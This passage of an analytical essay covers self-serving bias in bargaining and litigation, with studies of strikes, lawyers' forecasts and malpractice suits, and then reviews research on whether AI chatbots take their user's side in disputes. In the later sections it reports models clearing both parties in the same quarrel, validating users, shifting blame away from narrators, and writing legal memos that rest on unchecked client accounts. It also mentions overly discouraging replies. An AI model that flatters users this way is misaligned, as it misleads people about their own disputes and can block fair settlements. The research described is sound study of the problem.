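According to McAdams, 6% of the pairs who learned their role after reading failed to settle, compared with 28% of those who knew it from the start. The two sides' predictions and ideas of fairness also differed only in the second group, which is unsurprising because people who don't yet know their side cannot favour it. The settlement rate is more informative, because students who learned their side late still had half an hour to persuade themselves that their case was stronger, and few did so firmly enough to block a deal.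 This fits the researchers' hypothesis that it is easier to read evidence in a biased way than to revise an unbiased estimate later. Autor adds that once the researchers accounted for the differences in the two sides' perceptions, the timing of the roles no longer seemed to matter.

The students also had a reason to forecast honestly. A prediction within $5,000 of the judge's award earned a $1 bonus, as much as a claimant would gain from another $10,000 in the settlement. Failing to settle was expensive. After legal fees, the judge's award left the claimant with 56 cents and the defendant with $4.44, whereas a $30,000 settlement on the first bid would have left them with $3 and $7.

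Some of the benefit may instead have come from commitment. The students who read first had also written down a neutral forecast, and people tend to stick to what they have written.

Someone who asks a chatbot about her own dispute already knows which side she is on, so she resembles the students in the 28% group. She is probably biased before the chatbot replies.

*Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019) repeated the 1995 experiment in a computer laboratory. Pairs again settled less often when they knew their roles before reading, but the difference was much smaller. When the researchers compared models of the results, the most credible was one with no effect. They still call the replication successful because their results broadly match the original ones, but that seems generous. Knowing one's side while reading probably makes impasses more common, but the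 original difference of 22 percentage points is likely an overestimate.

### How two people draw different conclusions from one file

Babcock and Loewenstein attribute the bias to selective evaluation of information, in which people give more weight to the evidence that helps them. In the 1995 experiment, after bargaining, the students rated eight arguments for each side by how important a judge would consider them. Hippel and Hoeppner found that this self-serving weighing accounted for the whole effect of knowing one's role early. Because that effect was small and uncertain, the finding is fairly weak evidence. If their participants rated the arguments after bargaining, as in the 1995 experiment, some of those who had failed to settle may also have been justifying their decision.

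Thompson and Loewenstein got a different result when, after the salary negotiation, they asked the participants who had read the background to list as many facts as they could remember. On average, people recalled 4.18 facts that supported their own side and 3.52 that supported the other, but they rated the facts they recalled from each side as about equally important. The two findings may be compatible. People could rate only the facts they remembered, and they may have forgotten some of the other side's facts because they had dismissed them while reading.

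An AI adviser could help just by reminding people of the other side's points if they mainly forget them. But if they remember those points and discount them, a reminder may do nothing or, as Thompson and Loewenstein suggest, even make the bias worse. The adviser would then have to explain why a judge might take the other side's points seriously.

One-sided advice could do harm in both cases. A list of the user's best arguments gives her more to remember on her own side, and a confident rebuttal of the landlord's photographs gives her a reason to discount them. The salary experiment gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. For each additional fact that board members recalled in their own favour, relative to those they recalled for the teachers, the salary they thought fair was $37.50 lower. If each extra argument from a chatbot had the same effect, four would lower it by $150, which is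 large compared with the $355 that separated the two sides before bargaining. But this is a correlation, and board members who already wanted to pay less may have found the board's arguments easier to remember.

More information can also help people settle, depending on its form. Stanley and Coursey let the colour of a chip drawn from an urn decide the outcome of a "trial". When they allowed people to sample more chips beforehand, more pairs settled. A colour count leaves much less room for interpretation than 27 pages of testimony. Thomas later gave people a numerical estimate of the outcome and found no clear benefit from more accurate information. Still, a chatbot would probably divide the two sides less if it told both what judges usually award in similar cases than if it supplied arguments.

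Even a plain fact can make agreement harder if it suggests a second idea of fairness. Thompson and Loewenstein describe an experiment by Roth and Murnighan in which two people divided 100 lottery tickets, with one standing to win $20 and the other $5. The $20 player argued for an equal split. A $5 player who knew both prizes could argue for 80 tickets, since that would make their average winnings equal. Pairs failed to agree more often when the $5 player knew both prizes.

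Some researchers object to the term "self-serving". Spamann (2024) prefers "role-induced bias", because the bias persists after people have given up the role. *Role Induced Bias in Court* (Engel and Glockner, 2014) describes an experiment by Simon and colleagues in which participants were assigned roles in a case and told that a judge had already decided it. They read the evidence and gave their own verdicts, which favoured the side they had been assigned. Their reading of the evidence shifted in the same direction. They could not affect the result, so a wish to win does not fully explain the bias. Arguing for one side, or just preparing to, may be enough to change what people believe. If so, a chatbot that helps a tenant write a forceful demand letter might raise her confidence even if it never tells her she is right.

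### Past claims and past losses

People can disagree about fairness because of the history they bring to a negotiation, such as a broken promise or a sum they were counting on, as well as because of their assigned roles. In *Moral Property Rights in Bargaining*, Gächter and Riedl (2002) studied this with 45 pairs of students in Vienna, who played two department heads in the same firm. The one who did better in a general-knowledge quiz earned a claim to 1,660 points of salary, and the other earned a claim to 830. In all but one pair, a roll of the dice then cut the salary budget from 2,490 points to 2,050, which was too little to cover both claims. The pairs had 15 minutes to agree on a new division by exchanging offers and messages over a computer network. If they failed, neither person would receive any salary.

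The quiz result no longer gave either side any bargaining power. An equal split would have given each of them 1,025 points. A split in the old proportions would have given the winner about 1,367. Letting the loser keep the full 830 points would have given the winner 1,220, while letting the winner keep all 1,660 would have left the loser with 390. Before bargaining, each student stated what division a neutral arbitrator would consider fair. These judgments influenced the students' opening offers, concessions and deals. When the two students' judgments were incompatible, bargaining took longer, which helps explain why many pairs agreed only at the last minute.

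Words alone can create some sense of entitlement. McAdams describes an experiment by Hoffman and Spitzer in which one member of each pair had the power to choose how much money the two would receive, though they could also agree to share it. When the experimenters said nothing about who deserved this power, 61% of pairs divided the money almost equally. This fell to 50% when they said that the winner of a coin toss had "earned" the power, and to 32% when they said the same of the winner of a game. More than 90% of pairs still reached the most profitable agreement. An adviser who told only one side that she had earned the money might therefore get her a better deal without causing an impasse, as the basic model also implies.

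Other evidence on entitlement is weaker. In the ultimatum game, one person proposes how to divide a sum, and both get nothing if the other rejects the offer. Researchers had believed since 1994 that people who earn the right to propose make less generous offers than people who get it by chance. *The Entitlement Effect in the Ultimatum Game* reports three experiments with more than 1,250 participants, none of which reproduced this effect. Earning the right to make an offer is different from earning a sum of money that later disappears, so these results do not refute Gächter and Riedl. But their study was small, and its findings may not apply to tenants and landlords.

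Dezső and Loewenstein (2019), in *Self-serving invocations of shared and asymmetric history in negotiations*, kept the size of a past loss the same and changed only how it came about. Students in Budapest each earned 1,500 forints (a little under €5) for labelling pictures, but a coin toss decided who got paid. In some pairs, a single toss paid one student and left the other with nothing. In the rest, each student had a separate toss. When one won and the other lost, they were as unequal as the pairs with a single toss, but neither had gained at the other's expense.

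The two students then took a quiz, pooled their earnings and had three rounds to agree on how to divide them. If they failed, the pool shrank by a fifth and the computer divided the rest at random. Before bargaining, each student stated a fair share for themselves, with a bonus for coming close to the average answer of neutral judges. The table shows these shares as multiples of what each student had earned in the quiz, so 1.00 means a share equal to the student's own earnings.

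| | One toss for both | Separate tosses |
|---|---|---|
| Loser's fair share, according to losers | 1.35 | 1.14 |
| Loser's fair share, according to neutral judges | 1.54 | 1.06 |
| Winner's fair share, according to winners | 1.01 | 0.98 |
| Winner's fair share, according to neutral judges | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| Pairs that failed to agree | 22% | 7% |

Impasses were about three times as common among the 91 pairs with a single toss as among the 75 unequal pairs with separate tosses. The losers in the single-toss pairs thought they deserved compensation, and the winners disagreed. The neutral judges would have given the losers even more than they asked for, so most of the bias in these pairs was on the winners' side. An adviser that agreed with a loser would have been roughly right, while one that agreed with a winner would have encouraged him to resist a fair demand.

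Something similar could happen in the deposit dispute. The landlord may have kept the money because he misread the tenancy agreement. If a chatbot tells the tenant that he kept it to enrich himself at her expense, she may want compensation on top of the deposit, and he is unlikely to think he owes it.

### Why real disputes may turn out differently

The participants in these studies were mostly students, and the samples were often small. In the 1997 experiment, for instance, only ten pairs failed to settle. Participants may also have guessed what the researchers were looking for and acted accordingly. A student told to play the claimant might feel she ought to sound like one, although she has less reason to pretend when her prediction is private and accuracy earns a bonus.

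The experiments of 1993, 1995 and 1997 all used the Texas file, which contained plenty of material to support both sides. The judge awarded about a third of what the motorcyclist had asked for. There would be less room for biased reading if nearly all the documents favoured one side, so the results apply best to disputes that could go either way.

Babcock and colleagues doubt that experience would help professional negotiators and lawyers do much better than students. To discover her bias, a litigant would have to go to trial repeatedly and keep doing worse than she expected, and even then she might blame the judges. Stark and Milyavsky, who studied 468 students at 12 American law schools, note that earlier experiments found overconfidence and self-serving judgments of fairness among both lawyers and law students who played the role of counsel. The Texas experiments left out other motives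 that a lawyer in practice may have, such as protecting a reputation or keeping a client. They also left out defendants who face many similar claims and refuse to pay one for fear of encouraging the rest.

More time could weaken or strengthen the bias. Half an hour is short compared with the months a lawsuit can take, and in the salary experiment the two sides' ideas of fairness were closer after bargaining than before. Real litigants may also learn facts that correct their forecasts. But the students acquired their bias in a single session, from a role that meant nothing to them before they arrived. A tenant who lived in the flat for four years has had much longer to become convinced that she is right. The students also knew that their opponent had read the same pages, which a tenant and a landlord cannot assume about each other.

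## Strikes, lawsuits and the forecasts of lawyers

The students who bargained over the Texas accident had only a few dollars at stake. Teachers who strike lose pay, and a plaintiff who turns down a good offer may lose far more, so people in real disputes have stronger reasons to judge their positions accurately. The evidence suggests they still judge in their own favour. It is harder to show that this bias prevents deals outside a laboratory.

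### Comparable towns in Pennsylvania

When a union and a school board negotiate teachers' pay, both cite what nearby districts pay, but they have to decide which districts are comparable. Scientific American's *A Fun DIY Science Goodie* describes how Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein wrote to school-board presidents and teachers' union heads throughout Pennsylvania and asked each for a fair list of comparable districts. The board presidents consistently named towns with low teacher salaries, and the union heads named towns with high ones.

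Suppose the teachers in a district earn $50,000 on average, while the towns on the union's list pay $53,000 and those on the board's list pay $49,000. The union can demand a 6% raise and the board can offer nothing, and each can say it only wants to match the neighbours.

Babcock, Wang and Loewenstein (1996), in *Choosing the Wrong Pond*, combined the survey with data on contract negotiations. As they predicted, there was more strike activity where the districts on the union's list paid more relative to those on the board's. Similarly, the simulated strikes lasted longer when the two students disagreed more about the fair wage.

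The lists may not have caused the strikes, however. Autor points out that the leaders may have answered strategically, naming the towns they meant to cite in negotiations rather than the ones they thought comparable. Years of distrust between a union and a board might also lead to both incompatible lists and more strikes, even if the lists themselves had no effect. A bitter strike could also change which towns each side is willing to consider. The salary experiment dealt with this last problem by measuring disagreement before and after bargaining, which is hard to do in a survey of real districts.

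The study is still a useful check on the laboratory experiments because it found the same bias in people who negotiate over real salaries and budgets. The bias was also associated with strikes, as the experiments would predict. However, the study can't be used to estimate how many strikes would be avoided if both sides used the same list.

Most teacher contract negotiations in Pennsylvania ended without a strike. PSEA, a teachers' union in the state, counts an average of 27.6 teacher strikes a year between 1970 and 1992. That is about one strike a year for every 18 school districts, based on the 500 districts operating in the state at a later date. The share of negotiations that ended in a strike must have been higher, because many contracts last several years and so not every district negotiates each year.

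Calling a strike can be the right decision. Lyon, Kraft and Steinberg studied 772 American teacher strikes between 2007 and 2023 and found that they raised teachers' compensation by 8% on average. New money from state governments drove the gains. In the basic model, a strike destroys value that the two sides could have shared, but these strikes also brought in money from a third party. A union leader who expects such money may be right to hold out, and an adviser who encourages her may be giving good advice.

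A chatbot could easily affect which districts each side chooses for comparison. A union leader who asks for comparable districts that support a raise will probably get some, and so will a board president who asks for districts that support a freeze. If both instead asked for the ten districts closest to their own in size and living costs, they should get much the same list.

### Lawyers' forecasts and what happened next

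Lawyers might forecast better, since forecasting is part of their job. In *Insightful or Wishful*, Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues (2010) asked American lawyers to pick a case that they expected to go to trial within six to 12 months. The lawyers stated the least they would count as a win and estimated their chance of achieving at least that. The researchers later learned the outcomes of 481 cases across 44 states. About 70% were civil, and 59% of the total settled after all.

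On average, the lawyers gave themselves a 64% chance of reaching their goal, and 57% reached it. In civil cases, plaintiffs' lawyers accounted for nearly all of the excess confidence. Lawyers on each side gave themselves a 65% chance on average, but only 52% of the plaintiffs' lawyers reached their goal, compared with 63% of the defendants' lawyers.

These figures give a rough estimate of how much overconfidence adds to the expectation gap. Two opposing lawyers can both succeed, for example if one wants at least $50,000 for her client and the other wants to pay no more than $80,000. Their forecasts can therefore add up to more than 100% without either being wrong. In civil cases, the two sides' success rates add up to 114% and their forecasts to 130%. The difference suggests that overconfidence adds about 16 percentage points, roughly half of the 30-point gap that would block a settlement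 in the earlier example of a $100,000 claim with $30,000 in trial costs. This probably overstates the problem for lawsuits in general, because the lawyers chose cases they expected to reach trial, and in those cases somebody is likely to be too optimistic. The lawyers on the two sides also came from different cases, so the study didn't measure the gap directly.

Civil lawyers who put their chances above 75% expected to succeed 81% of the time on average but did so 63% of the time. Lawyers who put their chances at 45% or less were too pessimistic, expecting to succeed 27% of the time but doing so 48% of the time. Random errors in forecasting would produce some of this pattern, since the highest forecasts will include many that are too high by chance. The average shortfall across all the lawyers is better evidence of a bias.

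Babcock and colleagues had doubted that experience would remove the bias, and Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues found that lawyers with more than ten years in practice were as overconfident as the rest. One reason may be that lawyers remember their results as better than they were, and so see little reason to lower their next forecast. When the researchers asked them afterwards, 66% of the lawyers said they had achieved their goal, although only 57% had. Of the 208 who fell short, two thirds were pleased with the result.

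The researchers also asked some of the lawyers to list reasons why they might fail before giving their estimate. Eighteen of them declined to name any, and the group's average forecast was 64.3%, the same as that of the lawyers who were not asked. This suggests that a chatbot may not be able to correct a client's optimism just by asking what might go wrong.

The analysis left out 331 of the 859 lawyers who answered the first survey because their trials had been postponed until after the study ended. The study therefore provides less evidence about long disputes, in which optimism may have more time to grow or fade.

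Lawyers' confidence may also come before their role, because they choose their field, their firm and many of their clients. A lawyer who believes that most injured patients deserve compensation may end up representing injured patients. Eigen and Listokin (2012), in *Do Lawyers Really Believe Their Own Hype, and Should They?*, avoided this problem by studying moot-court competitions, in which law students argue a made-up appeal. The competitions, held at four American law schools over two years, assigned students to sides at random. Afterwards, the students overwhelmingly thought that the law favoured their side.

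Moot court takes far more work than reading a file for an experiment, and the result is further evidence that preparing one side's case can change what people believe. The more overconfident students got lower marks for advocacy from their writing instructors, perhaps because they failed to prepare for the other side's best points, or because weaker students were worse at both writing and judging the law.

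### Offers that litigants refused and later regretted

A lawyer's forecast matters most when the client has a settlement offer to accept or refuse. Kiser, Asher and McShane (2008), in *Let's Not Make a Deal*, compared the last offers in 2,054 California civil cases with what a judge, jury or arbitrator awarded. They took the cases from a publication that reports verdicts, covering November 2002 to December 2005. They counted a "decision error" whenever a party got a result no better than the offer it had refused. By that measure, plaintiffs erred in 61% of cases and defendants in 24%.

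| Result | Share of cases | Defendant's average last offer | Plaintiff's average last demand | Average award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff did no better than the offer | 61.2% | $48,700 | $565,800 | $5,700 |
| Defendant did no better than the demand | 24.3% | $222,400 | $770,900 | $1,910,900 |
| Award fell between the two | 14.5% | $191,300 | $918,600 | $467,800 |

Plaintiffs erred more often than defendants, but when they did, refusing the offer cost them $43,100 on average, compared with $1.14 million for defendants who erred. Earlier studies of California cases from the 1980s and early 1990s found similar error rates.

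A plaintiff can judge her case correctly and still do worse at trial than the offer she refused. Suppose she has a 40% chance of winning $100,000 and the defendant offers $20,000. Leaving legal costs aside, a trial is worth $40,000 to her on average, so she is right to refuse. But 60% of the time she will end up with nothing and count as having made an error.

The averages in the table support this more charitable reading. Across all the cases, defendants offered an average of about $112,000, plaintiffs demanded about $667,000 and the award was about $536,000. As groups, then, plaintiffs did better at trial than if they had accepted the last offers, and defendants did better than if they had paid the last demands. A few enormous verdicts account for much of the average award, and the comparison leaves out what each side spent on the trial. Still, it shows that a high error rate can exist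 without a large average bias. A settlement between the two positions would have saved both sides the expense of a trial, and the study does not show why they never reached one.

Pride does not seem to be the usual reason cases go to trial, at least according to lawyers. Kiser and colleagues cite earlier research by Gross and Syverud in which only three of 735 lawyers attributed a trial to a desire for vindication. This seems to conflict with the laboratory evidence that ideas of fairness predict impasse. But a client who feels cheated may tell her lawyer that the offer is too low, and the lawyer may remember only a dispute about money.

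The study covers only cases in which talks had failed, so it cannot show how often people refuse offers wisely or how often they accept bad ones. In a sample going back to 1964, the share of cases in which neither side erred fell from 27% that year to 14% in 2004, before litigants could consult chatbots. A further fall now would not necessarily be due to AI.

### Inferring optimism from malpractice settlements

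Researchers can seldom ask both sides of a real lawsuit what they expect, so Antonio Merlo and Xun Tang inferred those expectations from settlements. Florida requires the parties to a medical malpractice suit to attend a settlement conference before trial. In Merlo and Tang's model, the doctor makes one offer there, just large enough for the patient to accept. If patients typically accept $60,000 in cases where a win would bring $100,000, they must put their chance of winning at about 60%, ignoring the delay before trial. The share of cases that fail to settle then indicates how often the two sides are together too optimistic to settle.

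An early version, presented in 2016, covered 8,765 cases from 1978 to 1998, about 82% of which had settled. It estimated that, for the least severe injuries, patients on average thought they had a 46% chance of winning, while doctors put the patients' chance at 42%. In cases of death, the figures were 91% and 88%. The average gap between the two sides' estimates was between two and five percentage points at every level of severity.

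That gap is an average, and some pairs disagreed by much more. This may explain why 18% of cases did not settle, even though the average gap seems too small to prevent a settlement. When awards are large, a smaller gap is also enough to prevent one. With $500,000 at stake and $50,000 in total costs, any gap over ten points rules out a settlement. On these estimates, an adviser that corrected the few pairs who disagree most would do more good than one that made everybody slightly less optimistic.

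The estimates depend heavily on the model, which treats every failure to settle as a sign of optimism. If a doctor refuses to pay because a settlement would damage his reputation, the model counts him as confident of winning. The very high estimates for severe injuries also look odd given that courts ordered a payment in only 251 cases, a small minority of those that did not settle. Strong claims probably settled before trial, which would explain part of the difference. Doctors may also have paid generously because they feared a ruinous verdict, even if they thought it unlikely.

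In the published version, Merlo and Tang (2019) found that the two sides' combined optimism falls steadily as injuries become more severe, a pattern that the earlier estimates do not show. They also calculated that a cap on compensation would make settlement more likely and settlements smaller. This also follows from the basic model, because the same disagreement is worth fewer dollars when the award is smaller.

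Rice University's *Do unrealistic expectations lead to unsettled malpractice lawsuits?* (2019), which describes the published study of 6,405 cases, reports that patients thought they were more likely to win against a doctor with board certification, a specialist qualification. Certified doctors were also more pessimistic than others. Both sides were mistaken, because patients were in fact more likely to win when the doctor was not certified. A shared mistake need not prevent a settlement, but it can make certified doctors pay too much. If a chatbot corrected only the doctor, the most he would pay would fall while the patient's minimum stayed the same, so accurate advice might cause an impasse.

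### What the chatbot replaces

Comparing an agreeable chatbot with a perfect forecaster would make the chatbot look worse than it should, because the lawyers who advise people now are biased too. A chatbot that overstated a plaintiff's chances by ten percentage points would still do slightly better than the average plaintiff's lawyer in Goodman-Delahunty's study, who overstated them by 13 or 14 points. If it overstated a defendant's chances by ten points, its error would be about four times that of the average defendant's lawyer.

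Lawyers can also restrain their clients. *Death of a Settlement*, an article for practising lawyers, observes that most litigants feel they are losing during settlement talks, and that this feeling may be the most important reason why talks fail. A lawyer who has seen this many times, and knows what happens to people who refuse to settle, can warn a client before she walks out over the last $5,000, though the final decision is hers. A lawyer who often faces the same opponents has another reason to be sensible, because those opponents will remember absurd demands.

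Some evidence suggests that expert help improves the positions people take. In New Jersey, an arbitrator used to settle wage disputes between towns and their police officers or firefighters by choosing one side's final offer, and could not pick a figure in between. This system punishes wishful thinking because an extreme offer is likely to lose. *Strategic Bargaining Behavior, Self-Serving Biases, and the Role of Expert Agents*, by Ashenfelter and Dahl, studied the system's 18-year history and found that parties who acted alone did less well than those who hired expert agents. The agents may have talked their clients out of extreme offers or just presented the offers better.

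Fees also affect which cases lawyers want to pursue. *Estimating the Degree of Expert's Agency Problem* (Watanabe, 2007) explains that a lawyer who works for a share of the winnings and pays the costs himself is usually less willing than the client to pursue a case. In the earlier example, the lawyer receives a third of a $100,000 award and pays $15,000 in trial costs, so he would lose money on average by going to trial unless the chance of winning was above 45%. The client pays nothing if she loses, so even a 10% chance is worth pursuing for her. If he refuses the case, she learns something about its strength, but she also finds it harder to bring. A lawyer who charges by the hour has the opposite incentive, because he earns more from a longer dispute. A chatbot costs its user the same either way, so it has no reason to discourage a weak case or prolong a strong one.

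The effect of an agreeable chatbot therefore depends on what the person would have relied on instead. Suppose the defendant in the $100,000 claim will pay up to $55,000. After talking to the chatbot, the claimant puts her chance of winning at 75% and will accept no less than $60,000, so they cannot settle. The table uses invented estimates to show what might have happened without the chatbot.

| Instead of the chatbot | Her estimate of winning | Her minimum | Could they settle? |
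|---|---|---|---|
| A partisan lawyer | 80% | $65,000 | No |
| A sympathetic friend | 75% | $60,000 | No |
| No advice | 65% | $50,000 | Yes |
| A candid lawyer | 55% | $40,000 | Yes |

Here the chatbot prevents a settlement only if it replaces a candid lawyer or no advice. It changes nothing if it replaces an equally encouraging friend, and it brings the two sides $5,000 closer if it replaces the partisan lawyer. A friend who had also met the defendant might have been a better adviser than the chatbot, because she could have described his side of the story.

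Replacing a lawyer with a chatbot also makes a trial cheaper, which shrinks the settlement range even if the chatbot is candid. If the claimant represents herself and a trial costs her $5,000 instead of $15,000, the lowest settlement she would accept rises by $10,000, even if her estimate stays the same.

Nobody has yet measured how often each kind of replacement happens. The chatbot users in the JUSTICE survey were less likely than others to have seen a solicitor, but some may have turned to a chatbot because they could not afford a solicitor. The size of the claim is probably a better guide to what a chatbot replaces. A lawyer who took a third of the tenant's $1,500 deposit would earn at most $500, which would hardly pay for preparing the case. The tenant's realistic alternatives to a chatbot are a friend, a free advice service or nobody. A patient with a serious malpractice claim can usually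 find a lawyer if the claim is strong. If several lawyers turn her down, a chatbot that tells her to sue anyway removes a check that fee arrangements used to provide.

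## What AI advisers tell each side of a dispute

Researchers have tested what chatbots tell people in a dispute mainly on quarrels between friends, couples and relatives, and found that many models tell both parties they are in the right. There is less evidence on legal disputes. Nobody seems to have measured whether a model gives a claimant better odds than it gives the defendant in the same case, which matters most for settlement.

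### Why a chatbot tends to side with its user

Developers first train a language model on a large amount of text and then adjust it to give answers people like. Sharma and colleagues describe a common method, in which a second model learns to predict which answers people prefer and the developer trains the chatbot to give answers that the second model scores highly. If people prefer answers that agree with them, the chatbot learns to agree.

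People seem to have this preference, though it looks weak. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examined answers to 1,445 requests for advice in three datasets of the kind that developers use for this training. Of the answers people preferred, 38% validated the user's feelings or views, compared with 33% of those they rejected. The preferred answers were no more likely to accept the user's account of the situation without question, so ratings don't obviously explain why models do that.

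Claude's users also gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations that Sharma and colleagues flagged as likely to distort the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. In some of these conversations, Claude had called people "toxic" or "narcissistic" based only on the user's account. Fewer than one in a thousand conversations had a severe potential to distort beliefs, but such problems were more common when people asked about relationships.

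An AI adviser can also favor the user because it has only the user's account. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), Oisin Suttle and David Lillis, two academics in Ireland, studied how easily arguments sway AI models that act as judges. They instructed an advocate to make the strongest case for one party in 300 words or fewer, while staying honest and faithful to the facts. Suttle told Legal Futures, in *Groundbreaking test finds AI judges "too persuadable"*, that the models' legal conclusions "are substantially shaped by the arguments presented to them". In court, an opposing advocate would answer those arguments, but nobody answers for the landlord when the tenant consults a chatbot.

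The way a person tells the story can also change an AI's verdict. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) made 11 kinds of change to the wording of 2,939 moral conflicts and asked four models who was at fault. The rewording changed 12.4% of the verdicts. Verdicts that no one was at fault were the least stable, with 30.2% changing, so wording may matter most when each side has a point. Rewording doesn't always help the narrator. In one conflict, about a girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, 24 of the 26 changed verdicts moved blame onto the person telling the story.

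A chatbot can also say it might be wrong and then answer as if it were right. *What Did They Mean?* (2026) asked models about ambiguous social situations, and 63 of 72 replies used words such as "maybe" but still built the answer around a single interpretation. A warning that the chatbot has heard only one side will do little good if the rest of the reply assumes that side's account is true.

### The same conflict from both sides

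If a model tells a tenant that she is right in a dispute with her landlord, it may be flattering her or judging the dispute correctly. Researchers can test this by describing the same dispute from the landlord's side and checking whether the model then agrees with the landlord too.

Cheng and colleagues tested whether AI models would clear both sides of the same dispute. They used 1,591 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on who was in the wrong. Readers had sided with the poster in every case. The researchers had the language model GPT-4o rewrite each post from the other person's viewpoint, then gave both versions to 11 models and required a one-word verdict on whether the narrator was in the wrong. The score is the share of pairs in which a model cleared both narrators.

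In one pair, a 15-year-old is angry with their mother for going out for drinks at a sports bar without making dinner, and the mother, in her own version, asks about "a much-needed night" with her colleagues. A model that finds neither at fault has told both sides of the dispute that they are right.

On average, the models cleared both narrators of wrongdoing in 48% of pairs. The rate ranged from 15% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash to 68% for Meta's small Llama-3-8B. When the models could answer at length, they accepted both narrators' framing of the conflict in 76% of pairs and validated both narrators in 60%.

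A low score does not prove that a model is fair. A model that blamed everybody would never clear both people, and one that answered at random would do so in 25% of pairs. The test also doesn't let a model answer that neither person did anything wrong, which is sometimes reasonable.

The rewritten posts are also flawed. *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* (Wang, 2026) found that 52% of them had lost important details. If a rewrite left out details that made the second narrator look bad, a model could clear that narrator without being sycophantic. When Wang used only the faithful rewrites, the measured rate of sycophancy fell by 13 percentage points but remained substantial. The original test therefore probably overstates sycophancy, but it may be a better guide to what real opponents hear from AI advisers, because people also leave out details that make them look bad.

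*BayesBench* (2026) tested models in conversations of several turns about posts in which readers had blamed the poster. Whatever tone the poster took, the models shifted responsibility away from them, for example by blaming a third party or playing down the other person's reaction. When posters admitted some fault, models sometimes argued against the admission. In a negotiation, a landlord who tells a chatbot that he probably charged too much for the repainting is close to making a better offer, and a reply that he is being too hard on himself may stop him.

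### Whether newer models affirm less

In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) repeated the two-sided test in spring 2026 with 1,000 of the pairs and four newer models. They tested each model both through its API, which software developers and most researchers use, and through the app or website that the public uses. The table shows how often each model cleared both narrators.

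| Company | 2025 test, mostly through APIs | 2026 test, API | 2026 test, public app |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 40% (GPT-4o), 22% (GPT-5) | 20% (ChatGPT-5.3) | 45% |
| Anthropic | 15% (Claude Sonnet 3.7) | 22% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 38% |
| Google | 15% (Gemini 1.5 Flash) | 11% (Gemini 3 Flash) | 21% |
| DeepSeek | 65% (DeepSeek-V3) | 82% (DeepSeek-V4-Flash) | 43% |

In the first two columns, OpenAI's and Google's rates fell while Anthropic's and DeepSeek's rose, so there is no general decline. The models also differ in size and price, so not all of them are direct successors.

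The last column matters more for tenants in a dispute, because few of them use an API. Three of the four models cleared both people much more often in the app than through the API, and ChatGPT did so more than twice as often. Companies give their apps extra instructions, which may make the replies warmer, but Klem and Peters could not establish the cause. DeepSeek's app was also far less agreeable than its API. Nobody ran the 2025 test in the apps, so these figures can't show whether the apps have improved.

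Models may give the two sides more consistent answers if they reason at length first. Wang found that DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 cleared both narrators in 49% of pairs, compared with 66% for V3, which does not reason first. Klem and Peters switched off or limited reasoning where they could, so people who use a slower "thinking" mode may get more consistent answers than the table suggests.

A model can also become stricter in its verdicts without questioning the user's story more often. GPT-5 cleared both narrators about half as often as GPT-4o, but it accepted both of their framings in 81% of pairs, up from 74%. The difference in framing is less certain than the difference in verdicts because GPT-4o did the grading. Two people checked a sample of its grades for Klem and Peters. Where they agreed with each other, they found that 30% of the answers accepted the user's framing, whereas GPT-4o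 had found 52%.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5, which describes the company's tests of the model, reports that sycophancy is "markedly improved" compared with Sonnet 4.6. The company also used its study of personal-guidance conversations to improve the training of later models, according to the Indian news site ThePrint. The system card also mentions "wet blanket" responses, which suggests that a model can be too discouraging. If a chatbot discouraged both the tenant and the landlord, they might settle more easily, though one of them could give up too much.

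These reports do not show how often a newer model would side with both parties in the same dispute. OpenAI replaced ChatGPT-5.3 as its default model while Klem and Peters were still collecting answers, so even their results describe an app that had changed by the time they finished.

### The client's story and the court's findings

Unlike Reddit readers, who can judge only the story they are given, a court hears both sides of a lawsuit and decides what happened. *DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses court records to test how AI models handle a client's account. It draws on 461 decided cases from China and from US federal courts. For each case, legal experts wrote two versions of about 12 facts, one giving what the client believed and the other what the court's record showed. The client's belief was in dispute for roughly two thirds of the facts.

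An AI system then played the client, using only the client's version of the facts. The model under test played the lawyer and could question the client for up to ten turns before writing a memo on the case. A panel of other models compared the conversation and the memo with both versions.

Fact Coverage measures how many of the facts the lawyer model identified, whether or not it understood their legal meaning. Fact Resolution measures how many it also handled correctly in the memo. For a disputed fact, that means correcting the client's belief or pointing out that the evidence for it is weak. Suppose the landlord believes the tenancy agreement lets him charge for any repainting, but the court found that he could charge only for damage. A memo that repeats his belief would count toward Fact Coverage but not Fact Resolution.

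The table gives both scores for some of the 26 models, along with a third score, Inquiry. Inquiry measures the share of necessary follow-up questions, as judged by experts, that the model asked. All three scores run from 0 to 1.

| Model | Fact Coverage | Fact Resolution | Inquiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
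| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.81 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.67 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| LegalOne-8B (a specialised legal model) | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

GPT-5.5 correctly handled roughly 70% of the facts it picked up, and Grok handled about 55%. Newer models tended to do better. For example, DeepSeek's Fact Resolution score rose from 0.38 for R1 to 0.42 for V3.2 and 0.48 for V4-Pro.

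The models seldom made things up. On a separate score for whether the conversation supported the memo's claims, GPT-5.5 got 0.93 and most of the others got above 0.8. More often, they wrote a careful legal analysis of a story they had not checked. In a dispute over performance pay, Claude Opus 4.6 made no unsupported claims and covered 95% of the facts, but resolved only 10%. It built its memo on the client's theory that the employer had underpaid their wages. It should first have asked whether any contract or policy entitled the client to the bonus.

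Zhang and colleagues call this sycophancy in legal consultation. That may be too strong, since a model could also score low because it lacked legal knowledge or asked the wrong questions. They never had the employer consult the same model, so the test can't show that its advice would have favored him too. Either way, the client gets a professional-looking memo that supports what they already believed.

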